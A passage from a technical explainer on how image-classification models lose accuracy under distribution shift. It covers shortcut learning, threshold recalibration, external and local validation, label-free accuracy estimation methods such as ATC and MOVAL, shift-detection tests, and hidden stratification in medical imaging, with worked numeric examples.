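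Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets that all had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on new images from those hospitals and on images from Indiana. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the shortcut improved the network's score on new images from the same two hospitals, which is the score a model's maker would normally publish, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

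The risk is greatest when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another. A network could get a perfect score just by recognising the source. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns that this is likely in public collections of COVID-19 scans, especially when a model's accuracy on its own data is implausibly high. It cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset.

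Accuracy can also fall without a shortcut in the background. Moffett and colleagues' main model was trained on images in which radiologists had outlined the tumours, and it shows which parts of an image it compares with known examples. At Duke, 94% of the areas that most influenced it were inside the box around the tumour. At Emory practically all of them were, although the boxes there were looser. Its AUC still fell by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for a standard network trained without this guidance. A developer can rule out some shortcuts by checking that a model uses the right part of a picture, but cannot conclude from this that the model will work on new data.

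### A misplaced threshold or a lost ability to rank

A model can fail on new data because its threshold is in the wrong place, or because its scores no longer separate positives from negatives. The retinopathy study by Boumeshed and colleagues measured both, counting a grade of 2 or more, on a scale from 0 to 4, as a case for referral to a specialist. On Messidor-2, the network gave grade 0 to 86% of the images, although only 58% had that grade. Its sensitivity fell to 35.0%, while specificity rose from 93.9% to 96.6%.

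This pattern suggests that the scores had become too low. Boumeshed and colleagues found that the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was 0.187 on APTOS but 0.007 on Messidor-2, so a score of 0.05 would be clearly negative on APTOS and clearly positive on Messidor-2. To estimate the benefit of a new threshold fairly, they set it on four-fifths of the Messidor-2 images and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that each fifth was tested once.

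| | Original decision rule | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Referable images found | 160 of 457 (35.0%) | about 309 of 457 (67.6%) |
| False alarms | 44 of 1,287 (3.4%) | about 287 of 1,287 (22.3%) |
| All errors | 341 | about 435 |

The new threshold halved the number of missed cases but raised the total number of errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each cause, as in the threshold formula given earlier.

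No threshold could restore the original performance. The AUC had fallen from 0.984 to 0.795, so a random referable image now scored below a random non-referable one about 20% of the time instead of less than 2%. Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the images, and neither does any recalibration that maps higher scores to higher scores. Adjusting the cut-offs between all five grades raised the kappa from 0.455 to 0.583, which recovered about a third of the loss. To recover the rest, a developer would have to change the scores themselves, for example by correcting the preprocessing, fine-tuning the network or choosing another one.

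A new threshold is more likely to help the pneumonia model from Guangzhou. It raised false alarms on 41% of the normal X-rays, but its AUC was 0.949. Raising the threshold would probably remove many of the false alarms but also make the model miss a few more cases.

Recalibration needs labels from the new setting. Boumeshed and colleagues suggest that their result approximates what a few hundred labelled images could achieve, but they based each threshold on about 1,400. A threshold set on a few hundred would be less stable.

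### When models keep their order

Although every model in the ImageNet experiment lost accuracy, the models finished in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

A model with 80% accuracy on the original test would be expected to get 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 75% would get about 63%. A developer who chose the model with the higher published score would have chosen correctly, even though both scores were far too high. Small differences in published scores were less reliable. The models originally ranked first and fourth, with accuracies of 82.9% and 82.5%, both scored 72.2% on the new test, where they ranked third and first.

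Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for this pattern with more than 3,000 models and many pairs of datasets. The lines fit best after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. a and b are fitted to each pair of datasets. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy on the source data would fall to 69%, while one with 97.7% would fall only to 93%. Both drop by 0.5 on the Φ⁻¹ scale, but the weaker model loses about three times as many percentage points.

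R² measures fit and equals 1 when every point lies on the line. It was 0.996 for 219 models on the two ImageNet tests and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, settings, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. The fit was weaker for animal pictures from new cameras, with an R² of 0.881 for networks pre-trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those trained from scratch. The two groups also followed different lines, so two networks with equal source accuracy could have different accuracies on pictures from new cameras, depending on whether they were pre-trained.

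The line helps a developer choose between models, but it does not by itself give any model's accuracy on the target data, because a and b depend on that data. Finding them normally requires labeled target data, although some methods try to infer the line from how often models' predictions agree.

For tissue samples in Camelyon17, part of WILDS, accuracy on the source hospitals did not usefully predict accuracy at a new hospital. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at the new one from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95%. Pre-training on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation. Results for the retinopathy graders were similar. Boumeshed and colleagues trained four networks with the same recipe and different random seeds. Their kappas were between 0.873 and 0.893 on APTOS, but ranged from 0.327 to 0.455 on Messidor-2, where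 sensitivity ranged from 16% to 35%. The 35.0% in the table above is therefore from the best of the four networks.

The network that is more accurate on the source data can even be less accurate on the target data. Suppose the task is to tell two species apart, and the background matches the animal in 95% of the source pictures but only 50% of the target pictures. A network that uses only the background will get 95% on the source pictures and 50% on the target pictures, while one that ignores the background and recognises the animals might get 90% on both.

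In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such reversals in the tissue data and in four of five other datasets. For the tissue samples, they repeatedly retrained only the last layer of ten trained networks, varying the seed and the training time. Among versions of the same network, higher source accuracy often went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they put all ten networks in one graph and kept only versions with the same training time, which may be why earlier studies missed it. Some of the evidence comes from versions deliberately made to rely on different features, so the result does not show how often reversals occur among ordinary downloads. Reversals matter most for fine-tuning, because a developer who stops when source accuracy is highest may keep a version that is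 less accurate on the target.

Wrong labels in the training data can also cause a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added label errors to images of handwritten digits and satellite images that contained shortcuts. Source and target accuracy rose together when there were few errors, but when there were many, models that were more accurate on the source data were less accurate on the target. In the satellite experiment, this happened only when the networks trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, and stopping earlier restored the usual relation.

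A developer can therefore use published scores to shortlist models, but should test several on local images before choosing one. The shortlist should include models trained on different data, because their published ranking is the least certain to hold on those images.

### One external test or a test at every site

A successful external validation covers only what changed between the two datasets:

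- A test across time uses later data. The satellite images in WILDS come from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for the test.
- A test across places uses a new site. The 2018 animal study used alternate days for training and testing because a single cut-off date would have added changes in vegetation and species.
- A test across devices uses another scanner or camera, ideally on similar patients or scenes. The move from Duke to Emory changed the machines and the patients together, so it cannot show the effect of the machines alone.
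- A test across populations uses different patients, animals or objects, such as the older people on whom the neck-fracture detector lost specificity.

A model that has worked at a second hospital may still fail when the first one buys a new scanner.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that people treat one or two external tests as proof that a medical model is safe and reliable in general. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble data from the hospitals that will use the model. Some models also use information about how a hospital works, so there is no reason to expect them to perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. The paper cites a widely used American model for predicting sepsis. After criticism of the model's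 performance in hospitals, its developer announced that it would fine-tune the model for each hospital.

One proposal is for each site to test the model before using it and repeat the test at intervals. The first test can use old records. The site can then run the model in silent mode, recording its outputs without acting on them and later comparing them with what turned out to be true. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues object to demanding broad generalisability, because a model that works only in some settings can still be useful there.

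In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that one good external result is not enough, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They conclude that researchers should test models in many places and periods, and learn how much performance varies. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) also emphasise external validation and robustness tests as a way to estimate performance across settings.

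For a developer deciding about one site, the case for local testing is stronger. The drops in the table above range from nothing to more than half of a model's sensitivity, and nobody could have predicted them from the source results. An external test is still useful beforehand, because a model that has kept its AUC at ten varied hospitals is a better candidate for local testing than one tested only at its original hospital. A site can also learn from a consistent failure on the type of scanner it uses, even if its own sample is too small to reveal the problem.

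Small samples are the main weakness of the local approach. A clinic that sees 20 positive cases a year cannot measure sensitivity precisely, since 18 correct out of 20 gives an interval of 70% to 97%. If it tests every three months, its results will vary widely by chance alone. It may have to pool its cases with similar sites that use the same equipment and labelling rules, and check separately that its own results do not differ greatly from the rest.

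Youssef and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent period. The site would then have to test the tuned model on later cases. It would also need to retest after replacing a camera or scanner, changing the image-processing software, or changing the labelling rules, because a failure could otherwise go unnoticed for months until the next scheduled test.

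## Estimating accuracy without labels

A site that tests its model regularly has to label new images each time. Unlabelled images cost almost nothing because the system collects them anyway, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from a model's outputs alone. Some estimates have been within a percentage point of the true accuracy, and others have been off by 20 points or more. The size of the error depends on how the target data differ from the source data, which cannot be fully determined from unlabelled images.

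### What unlabelled images leave open

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a limit on all methods that estimate accuracy without target labels. Even a developer who knows the exact source distribution, including its labels, and how often each input occurs in the target can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for q(y|x), the probability of each label given a target input.

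Two different versions of q(y|x) can both fit what the developer knows. For example, a group of images might be 90% positive under the first version and 10% positive under the second. A model that labels the whole group negative would then have an error rate of 90% or 10% on it, depending on which version is true. The images are the same in both cases, so the correct error rate cannot be determined from the images alone. Every method therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, even if nobody has stated it.

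Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bell curves. Each input is a single number x, such as the darkness of a spot on a scan. The mean of x is −1 for negatives and 1 for positives, and the standard deviation is 1 for both. Half of the source cases are positive, and the model predicts "positive" when x is above 0.5, so its source error rate is 18.8%. In the target, the distribution of x looks like a mixture of 90% from the left curve and 10% from the right curve.

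Under label shift, the distribution of x within each class is the same as in the source, so 10% of the target cases must be positive. The model raises a false alarm on 6.7% of negatives and misses 30.9% of positives, so its error rate is 0.9 × 6.7% + 0.1 × 30.9% = 9.1%. Under covariate shift, the chance that a case is positive at a given x is the same as in the source, 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). Averaging the model's chance of error over the target inputs gives 18.0%.

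| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at x = 0 that are positive | 10% | 50% |
| Cases at x = 1 that are positive | 45% | 88% |
| All target cases that are positive | 10% | 28% |
| Model's error rate | 9.1% | 18.0% |

Depending on which of the two assumptions a developer makes, the same unlabelled data imply that the error rate has halved or that it has hardly changed. Garg and colleagues state that the two rates differ for every model. This is not quite right, because both assumptions give 15.9% when the cut-off is 0, but a developer cannot count on the rates matching.

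Performance on individual classes is even harder to estimate. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that, if the shift can take any form, a developer can use unlabelled inputs to describe how the inputs have changed, but needs labelled target data to guarantee performance on each class.

### Estimates from confidence scores

The simplest estimate is average confidence, the mean of the model's highest score for each target image. If the mean is 0.75, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on the target data, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images.

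Difference of confidences (DoC) partly corrects for this by starting from the known accuracy on labelled source images:

estimate = source accuracy + mean target confidence − mean source confidence.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts high scores instead of averaging them. The developer measures the error rate on labelled source images, then chooses a threshold t so that the share of source scores below t equals that error rate. The estimated target error rate is the share of target scores below t.

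Take ten source images, of which the model classifies eight correctly, and ten unlabelled target images:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.66, 0.60 | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.83, 0.75, 0.68, 0.65, 0.61, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Scores above 0.70 | 8 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | unknown |

With a source accuracy of 80%, two of the ten source scores must be below the threshold, so the threshold can be any value between 0.66 and 0.78. At a threshold of 0.70, ATC estimates 50% accuracy because five of the ten target scores are above it. Average confidence gives 75%, and DoC gives 80% + 75% − 85% = 70%. Without target labels, the developer cannot tell which of the three estimates is closest to the true accuracy.

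The two source images that score below ATC's threshold can differ from the two that the model got wrong. One of the errors may have scored 0.95, as long as one correct prediction scored below the threshold. These two kinds of exception cancel out in the source data by construction, and the estimate is right if they also cancel out in the target data. If the model starts making many confident mistakes, they no longer cancel out, and the estimate is too high.

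ATC can use negative entropy instead of the highest score. Negative entropy is the sum of p log p over the scores p for all classes. Scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same maximum as scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the second prediction counts as less certain.

Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in one simple case. The model is a linear classifier that uses a reliable feature and a shortcut, and the only change between source and target is how often the shortcut matches the label. The estimate is correct however much the shortcut weakens. The proof no longer holds if the reliable feature changes too. For example, ATC overestimates accuracy when that feature's values cover a narrower range in the target.

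### Reweighting for covariate shift and label shift

If the developer is willing to assume covariate shift, importance weighting follows directly from the definition. Each labelled source image counts in proportion to how much more common such images are in the target:

target error rate = source average of [ q(x)/p(x) × error ],

where "error" is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Consider 1,000 labelled source pictures, 800 taken by day with 40 errors and 200 taken at night with 60 errors. The source error rate is 10%. If only 20% of the target pictures are from daytime, each day picture gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each night picture a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated error rate is (40 × 0.25 + 60 × 4)/1,000 = 25%.

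The weights make the estimate less precise, because it now depends mainly on the 200 night pictures. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of unweighted images is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which gives 308 here instead of 1,000. If the target includes pictures of snow but the source has none, weighting cannot supply the missing information.

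Few shifts can be described by a single label such as day or night, and estimating q(x)/p(x) for whole images is very difficult. A cruder version groups the images by confidence score and weights each group by its share of the target divided by its share of the source. For tabular data, Amoukou and colleagues avoid estimating the full ratio by looking for the smallest change in the source weights that makes chosen statistics match the target's. They match a ten-bin histogram of each feature and of the model's prediction, because matching averages alone is not enough. For example, a source with values of −1 and 1 and a target with values of −2 and 2 have the same average but no values in common. The method's error estimates were 30% to 70% better than those of earlier methods, but Amoukou and colleagues warn that no reweighting can help if source and target follow incompatible rules.

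For label shift, the developer needs the new class frequencies, which they can work out from the model's predictions and its known error rates. With prevalence π in the target, the share of positive predictions is

r = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π),

which rearranges to

π = (r − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The detector in the first section had 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If it marks 21.4% of the target images as positive, then π = (0.214 − 0.2)/0.7 = 2%, and the estimated accuracy is 80.2%, as before. With more than two classes, the developer finds the class frequencies by solving a set of linear equations based on the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. The equations have a unique solution only if no class's column in the table is a weighted sum of the others. *Efficient Inference under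 Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) starts from a rough guess and refines it in two further stages to get more precise estimates from the same data.

The result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates, especially for rare classes. If the detector's specificity in the target were 78% instead of 80%, it would mark 23.4% of the images as positive, and the formula would give a prevalence of 4.8%. If the specificity were 82%, the formula would give −0.8%. Prevalence can't be negative, so this result is a sign that the label-shift assumption may be wrong.

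In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how much damage the wrong assumption can do. Their model predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service, partly from how much they listen. In one simulation, the service had more customers who listened little. In another, a software fault replaced the activity figures of half the customers with zero. Both changes make customers look less active, but only the first makes them more likely to leave.

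| Error in the estimated F1 score | Customers changed | Data fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Method that assumes the labels stayed the same | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held and worse than doing nothing when it did not. A developer of an image system can face the same choice. For example, camera-trap pictures may become darker because more animals come at night or because dirt has covered the lens.

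### Disagreement between models

Another approach uses a second network trained on the same data with a different random seed, and estimates the error rate as the share of target images on which the two networks disagree. With two classes, they disagree when one is right and the other is wrong. If each is wrong on 20% of the images, they disagree on 40% when they share no mistakes, on 20% when they share half of them, and on none when they share them all. The estimate is therefore right only if half of each network's mistakes are shared.

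Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that networks with the same architecture and training data may well make the same mistakes after a shift. Their disagreement then underestimates the error rate. This method is also impractical for most reusers, who lack the data to train the second network.

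Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use several existing two-class models and need no labels at all, but they assume that the models' errors are independent. A simple case shows how this can work. If models 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on both classes, they agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). If this is called g₁₂, then

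2g₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Three models give three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies. If models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the images, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%, then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. If model 1 is better than guessing, its accuracy is 90%, and those of models 2 and 3 are 80% and 70%. However, downloaded image models often share pre-training data, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make the models agree more often and look more accurate than they are.

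### How far off the estimates have been

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many pairs of datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. For most of the estimates, they first recalibrated the model by temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a constant chosen on source data.

| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | Importance weighting | Disagreement | ATC |
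|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| ENTITY-13, unseen kinds | 21.6 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| NONLIVING-26, unseen kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC's average error was only 0.80 points on the natural ImageNet shifts, which include the replicated test set described in the previous section. The last two rows come from a benchmark that merges ImageNet classes into broader ones and tests on kinds of object missing from the training data, as if a network had to recognise dogs of new breeds. ATC's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across the benchmark's four versions. It still beat the alternatives, but an estimate of 80% that could easily be 18 points too high is of little use for deciding whether to deploy a model.

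Garg and colleagues adjusted DoC by fitting a line to labelled results from familiar kinds of object, then applied the adjusted method to unfamiliar kinds. On one version of the benchmark, the adjustment reduced DoC's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still higher than the 10.2 points for unadjusted ATC.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods with a free tool called MOVAL. Earlier methods use one threshold or temperature for all classes, which works badly when some classes are rare, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. MOVAL fits a separate value for each predicted class and averages three estimators. It can estimate sensitivity, precision, F1 and AUC as well as accuracy.

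Li and colleagues report 6,572 test settings, but these come from 449 different shifts. They counted each shift once for each of five metrics and added reruns with other training methods or less data. Only 28 of these shifts were real changes of hospital or scanner, and the rest were artificial, such as noise and blur. The table shows the average errors in points, including those for segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an organ or lesion.

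| Task and metric | Best earlier method | MOVAL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 | 36% |
| Classification, AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 | 22% |
| Classification, F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 | 28% |
| Classification, sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 | 18% |
| Classification, precision | 27.3 | 24.1 | 12% |
| Segmentation in 2D, F1 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 51% |
| Segmentation in 3D, F1 | 16.1 | 7.7 | 52% |

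The relative gains are large, but with an error of 16 points in sensitivity, a developer often could not tell a model that finds 90% of cases from one that finds 75%. Some results were also much worse than the averages. The average error of 7.7 points for 3D segmentation combines errors of about two points in three groups of tests with an error of 25.5 points for brain lesions on 12 scanners that were not in the model's training data. One of the single methods had an error of only 16.8 points on those scanners, but a developer without labels could not have known that it was the best choice.

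For skin lesions from seven other collections, MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 3.9 points for accuracy, 23.2 for F1 and 23.0 for sensitivity. A good estimate of accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how many melanomas a model will miss.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in equipment or imaging settings. They advise users to check that the labelling rules and the patient population have not changed, and say that MOVAL works best when the class frequencies are also similar. If the shift may be more severe, they recommend labelling a small sample of the target data.

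### When the developer has no source data

DoC, ATC, importance weighting and MOVAL all need labelled source images, so many reusers cannot apply them directly. Reusers can compute average confidence without these images, but need them for the recalibration that makes its error tolerable. On the satellite images, its average error was 33.5 points without recalibration and 12.8 with it.

The maker of a model could solve much of this problem by publishing a few extra numbers. Someone reusing the model needs only the threshold to apply ATC, and only the sensitivity and specificity, which some model cards already state, to apply the label-shift formula. Li and colleagues recommend supplying a fitted copy of MOVAL with every pre-trained model. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) uses the same idea to recalibrate graph neural networks, carrying over only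 one threshold from the source model. All of these numbers are specific to the model's weights and preprocessing, so they are no longer valid after fine-tuning.

Zang and colleagues use the class frequencies in the training data instead of the source images. Their method, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), matches the model's outputs to labels in those proportions with the smallest possible total mismatch. Suppose a two-class model gives eight images a 0.9 chance of being positive and two images a 0.1 chance. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 10%. If half of the training images were positive, POT has to match three of the eight apparent positives to the label "negative", with a mismatch of 0.9 each. The other seven images have a mismatch of 0.1 each, so the estimated error rate is (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1)/10 = 34%. If half of the ten images really are positive, at least three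 of the eight positive predictions must be wrong, so the true error rate is at least 30%.

They tested this on radar that detects ships and buoys at sea, where waves create changing interference. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and applied each detector to 70 other recordings. To keep the many easy recordings from dominating the result, they averaged the estimation errors separately within bands of the true error rate. ATC and the other standard methods were off by 27 to 38 points, and POT by 4 to 10. A variant of POT with a threshold was off by only 2 to 6 points, but it requires labelled source data.

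The class frequencies in these recordings were assumed to be stable, which suits POT but rules out the label shift that many reusers face. If a perfect, fully confident model was trained on data with 50% positives, POT would estimate a 30% error rate on target data with 80% positives. POT can also miss errors that cancel out. If the model confidently mislabels equal numbers of positives and negatives, the totals still match and POT estimates an error rate of zero.

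*Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2023) estimates accuracy using only the downloaded model and the unlabelled target images. The method adapts a copy of the model to the target images using predicted labels, then measures how often the copy and the original disagree. It also alters the copy's input images slightly to limit the effect of wrong predicted labels. The paper reports better estimates than methods that use labelled source data. But the copy starts with the original's mistakes, and any that remain after adaptation do not show up as disagreement.

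A developer who has already labelled a local sample can also use it as the source data when conditions later change, such as with a new season or a new camera. The developer can set an ATC threshold on that sample without seeing the maker's data.

### Tests that detect a shift

Detecting a change in the inputs is easier than estimating accuracy. A shift test compares two sets of data to assess whether they could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Garg and colleagues cite *Failing Loudly* (2019), a comparison of such tests by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, as evidence that detection is possible in practice.

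Images contain too many pixels to compare directly, so a developer can compare a summary, such as the model's highest score for each image. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two sets of scores:

D = max over v of | share of source scores below v − share of target scores below v |.

With n images in each set, chance alone produces a gap larger than about 1.36 √(2/n) one time in twenty. With 500 images per set, this threshold is 0.086. If 60% of the source scores and 70% of the target scores are below 0.9, the gap is at least 0.10 and the test detects a shift. Another method is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it does better than guessing on new images, the two sets differ.

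Neither test measures whether a shift reduces accuracy. With 50,000 images in each set, the limit for D falls to 0.0086, so the test will detect differences far too small to matter. A large shift can also be harmless. In the pneumonia study described earlier, a network could tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly, but that alone does not mean a pneumonia detector would fail at either one. A shift may even improve accuracy if the new images are easier.

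Shift tests can also miss a drop in accuracy. Concept shift, such as a new definition of pneumonia, changes neither the model's scores nor the estimates from ATC and average confidence. A test based on scores may miss a new species if the model classifies it with high confidence as a species it was trained on.

These tests are most common after deployment, when correct labels arrive late or not at all. A bank, for example, may learn only months later whether a borrower has defaulted. The reuser usually compares each day's or week's inputs with those from a reference period in which the model worked well. The reference can come from the time of the local test, so this does not require the maker's data either. A daily test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes, so the reuser needs to set a stricter limit or raise an alarm only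 when results exceed the limit several days in a row.

Leest and colleagues report that engineers rely on such alerts even though the alerts are only weakly related to losses in performance. Losing a whole group of input columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in updating another column may seriously reduce performance. They recommend finding out what changed and reproducing it on labelled reference data. For example, if a software update compresses camera pictures more strongly, the developer can compress the old labelled pictures the same way and rerun the model on them. The resulting accuracy reflects the compression, but not any change in the animals or the weather.

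### Checking an estimate with a few labels

A small random sample of labelled target images can reveal a badly wrong estimate. Suppose ATC estimates 85% accuracy on 10,000 images, and the developer labels 100 of them. If the model is right on 72, the 95% Wilson interval is 62.5% to 79.9%, so the developer should reject the estimate. If it is right on 80, the interval is 71.1% to 86.7%, which is consistent with the estimate of 85% but also with a true accuracy of 72%.

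The number of labels needed depends on how large an error in the estimate the developer needs to catch. If the estimate is 85% and the true accuracy is 75%, about 115 labels give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true accuracy is 82%, the same chance requires about 1,160 labels. With that many labels, measuring accuracy directly is usually good enough, and the label-free estimate is mainly useful for making the direct measurement more precise through prediction-powered inference.

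The developer can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling separately above and below the ATC threshold. In this example, 8,500 images score above it and 1,500 below. If 10 of 100 labelled images above the threshold are wrong and 30 of 100 below it are right, the corrected accuracy is 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 30% = 81%. ATC's estimate was too high because the wrong predictions above the threshold (about 850) outnumber the correct ones below it (about 450). Both counts have sampling error, but comparing them shows which part of ATC's assumption failed.

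Labels can also help predict which images the model will get wrong. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) divide a small labelled target sample in two. They mark each of the model's predictions on the first part as right or wrong, then train a second, simpler model to predict these marks. This audit model can use the image's features and the original model's scores, and needs none of the original training data.

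They use the second part to produce prediction sets, which list several possible labels when a single answer would be too uncertain. They score each labelled image by how badly its true label fits the models' outputs. With 99 such images and a goal of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, and the set for a new image includes every label that scores at or below it. As long as new images come from the same distribution as the labelled target sample, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, however the target differs from the source.

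This guarantee holds only on average. A model that has memorised 90% of the cases it is used on can reach 90% coverage while failing on all the others. The audit model reduces this problem by identifying cases where the original model is unreliable, so that they can be given larger prediction sets. In experiments, this improved coverage of the difficult cases, but a small labelled sample limits how well the audit model can recognise them.

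## Failures hidden by a good average

A correctly measured accuracy can still hide a group of images on which the model usually fails. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary images, which make up 98% of the total, and on 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%. Raising its accuracy on the rarer images to 95% would add only 1.1 points to the overall figure, which is about the standard error of a random sample of 500 images.

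A sample of that size contains about ten images from the weak group. If the model is right on four of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy on the group runs from 17% to 69%. The developer can calculate this interval only if someone has recorded which images belong to the group.

### Unlabelled groups in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The term means that the data contain distinct, unlabelled groups on which a model may perform differently. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

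They first studied CIFAR-100, whose 60,000 small pictures fall into 20 broad classes, each with five narrower ones. They trained a network on only the broad labels, then measured its accuracy on each narrow class. Accuracy on the worst narrow classes was more than 30 points below that of their broad class. Shuffling the narrow labels within each broad class reduced the variance in accuracy between groups by 66% on average, so chance could not explain most of the differences. When the researchers removed three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%, but accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%.

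They found similar gaps in three collections of X-rays:

| Task and metric | Overall | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures, sensitivity | 98.1% | Subtle fractures, 90.0% | Moderately displaced fractures, 100% |
| Abnormal limbs, AUC | 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease, 0.76 | Metal implants, 0.98 |
| Collapsed lungs, AUC | 0.87 | No chest drain, 0.77 | Chest drain, 0.94 |

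The collapsed-lung result is the most worrying. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the condition may still be life-threatening in patients without one. About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set already had a drain, so the overall AUC mainly reflected performance on patients who no longer needed the diagnosis. The network had probably learned to use the drain as a shortcut.

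A model can perform poorly on a group that isn't rare. Joint disease was more common than metal implants among the abnormal limbs, but it is harder to see, and the original labels marked only 60% of the cases as abnormal. The hip result is less precise because it includes only 38 subtle fractures, and the model missed about four of them.

For the hips and limbs, the researchers used group labels that a radiologist had already added. With such labels, you can find only the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. A radiologist found the problem with drains by examining the model's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. Reviewing errors this way takes less labelling, but a person can easily overlook a pattern that appears in only a few images.

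### Searching for weak groups automatically

To find subgroups automatically, a program turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and then clusters the vectors. The developer compares the model's error rates between clusters. Using a simple version of this method on images of collapsed lungs, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues obtained a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images showed a drain and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. The method did not separate limb X-rays with metal implants from those without, as images with implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

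Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, also used the model's errors to form the clusters. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP, a network that learned from pictures and their captions, turns each image into a vector.
2. A program looks for groups of images that have similar vectors, similar correct labels and similar predictions from the tested model.
3. CLIP can turn text into vectors too, so the program describes each group with phrases whose vectors are close to those of its images.

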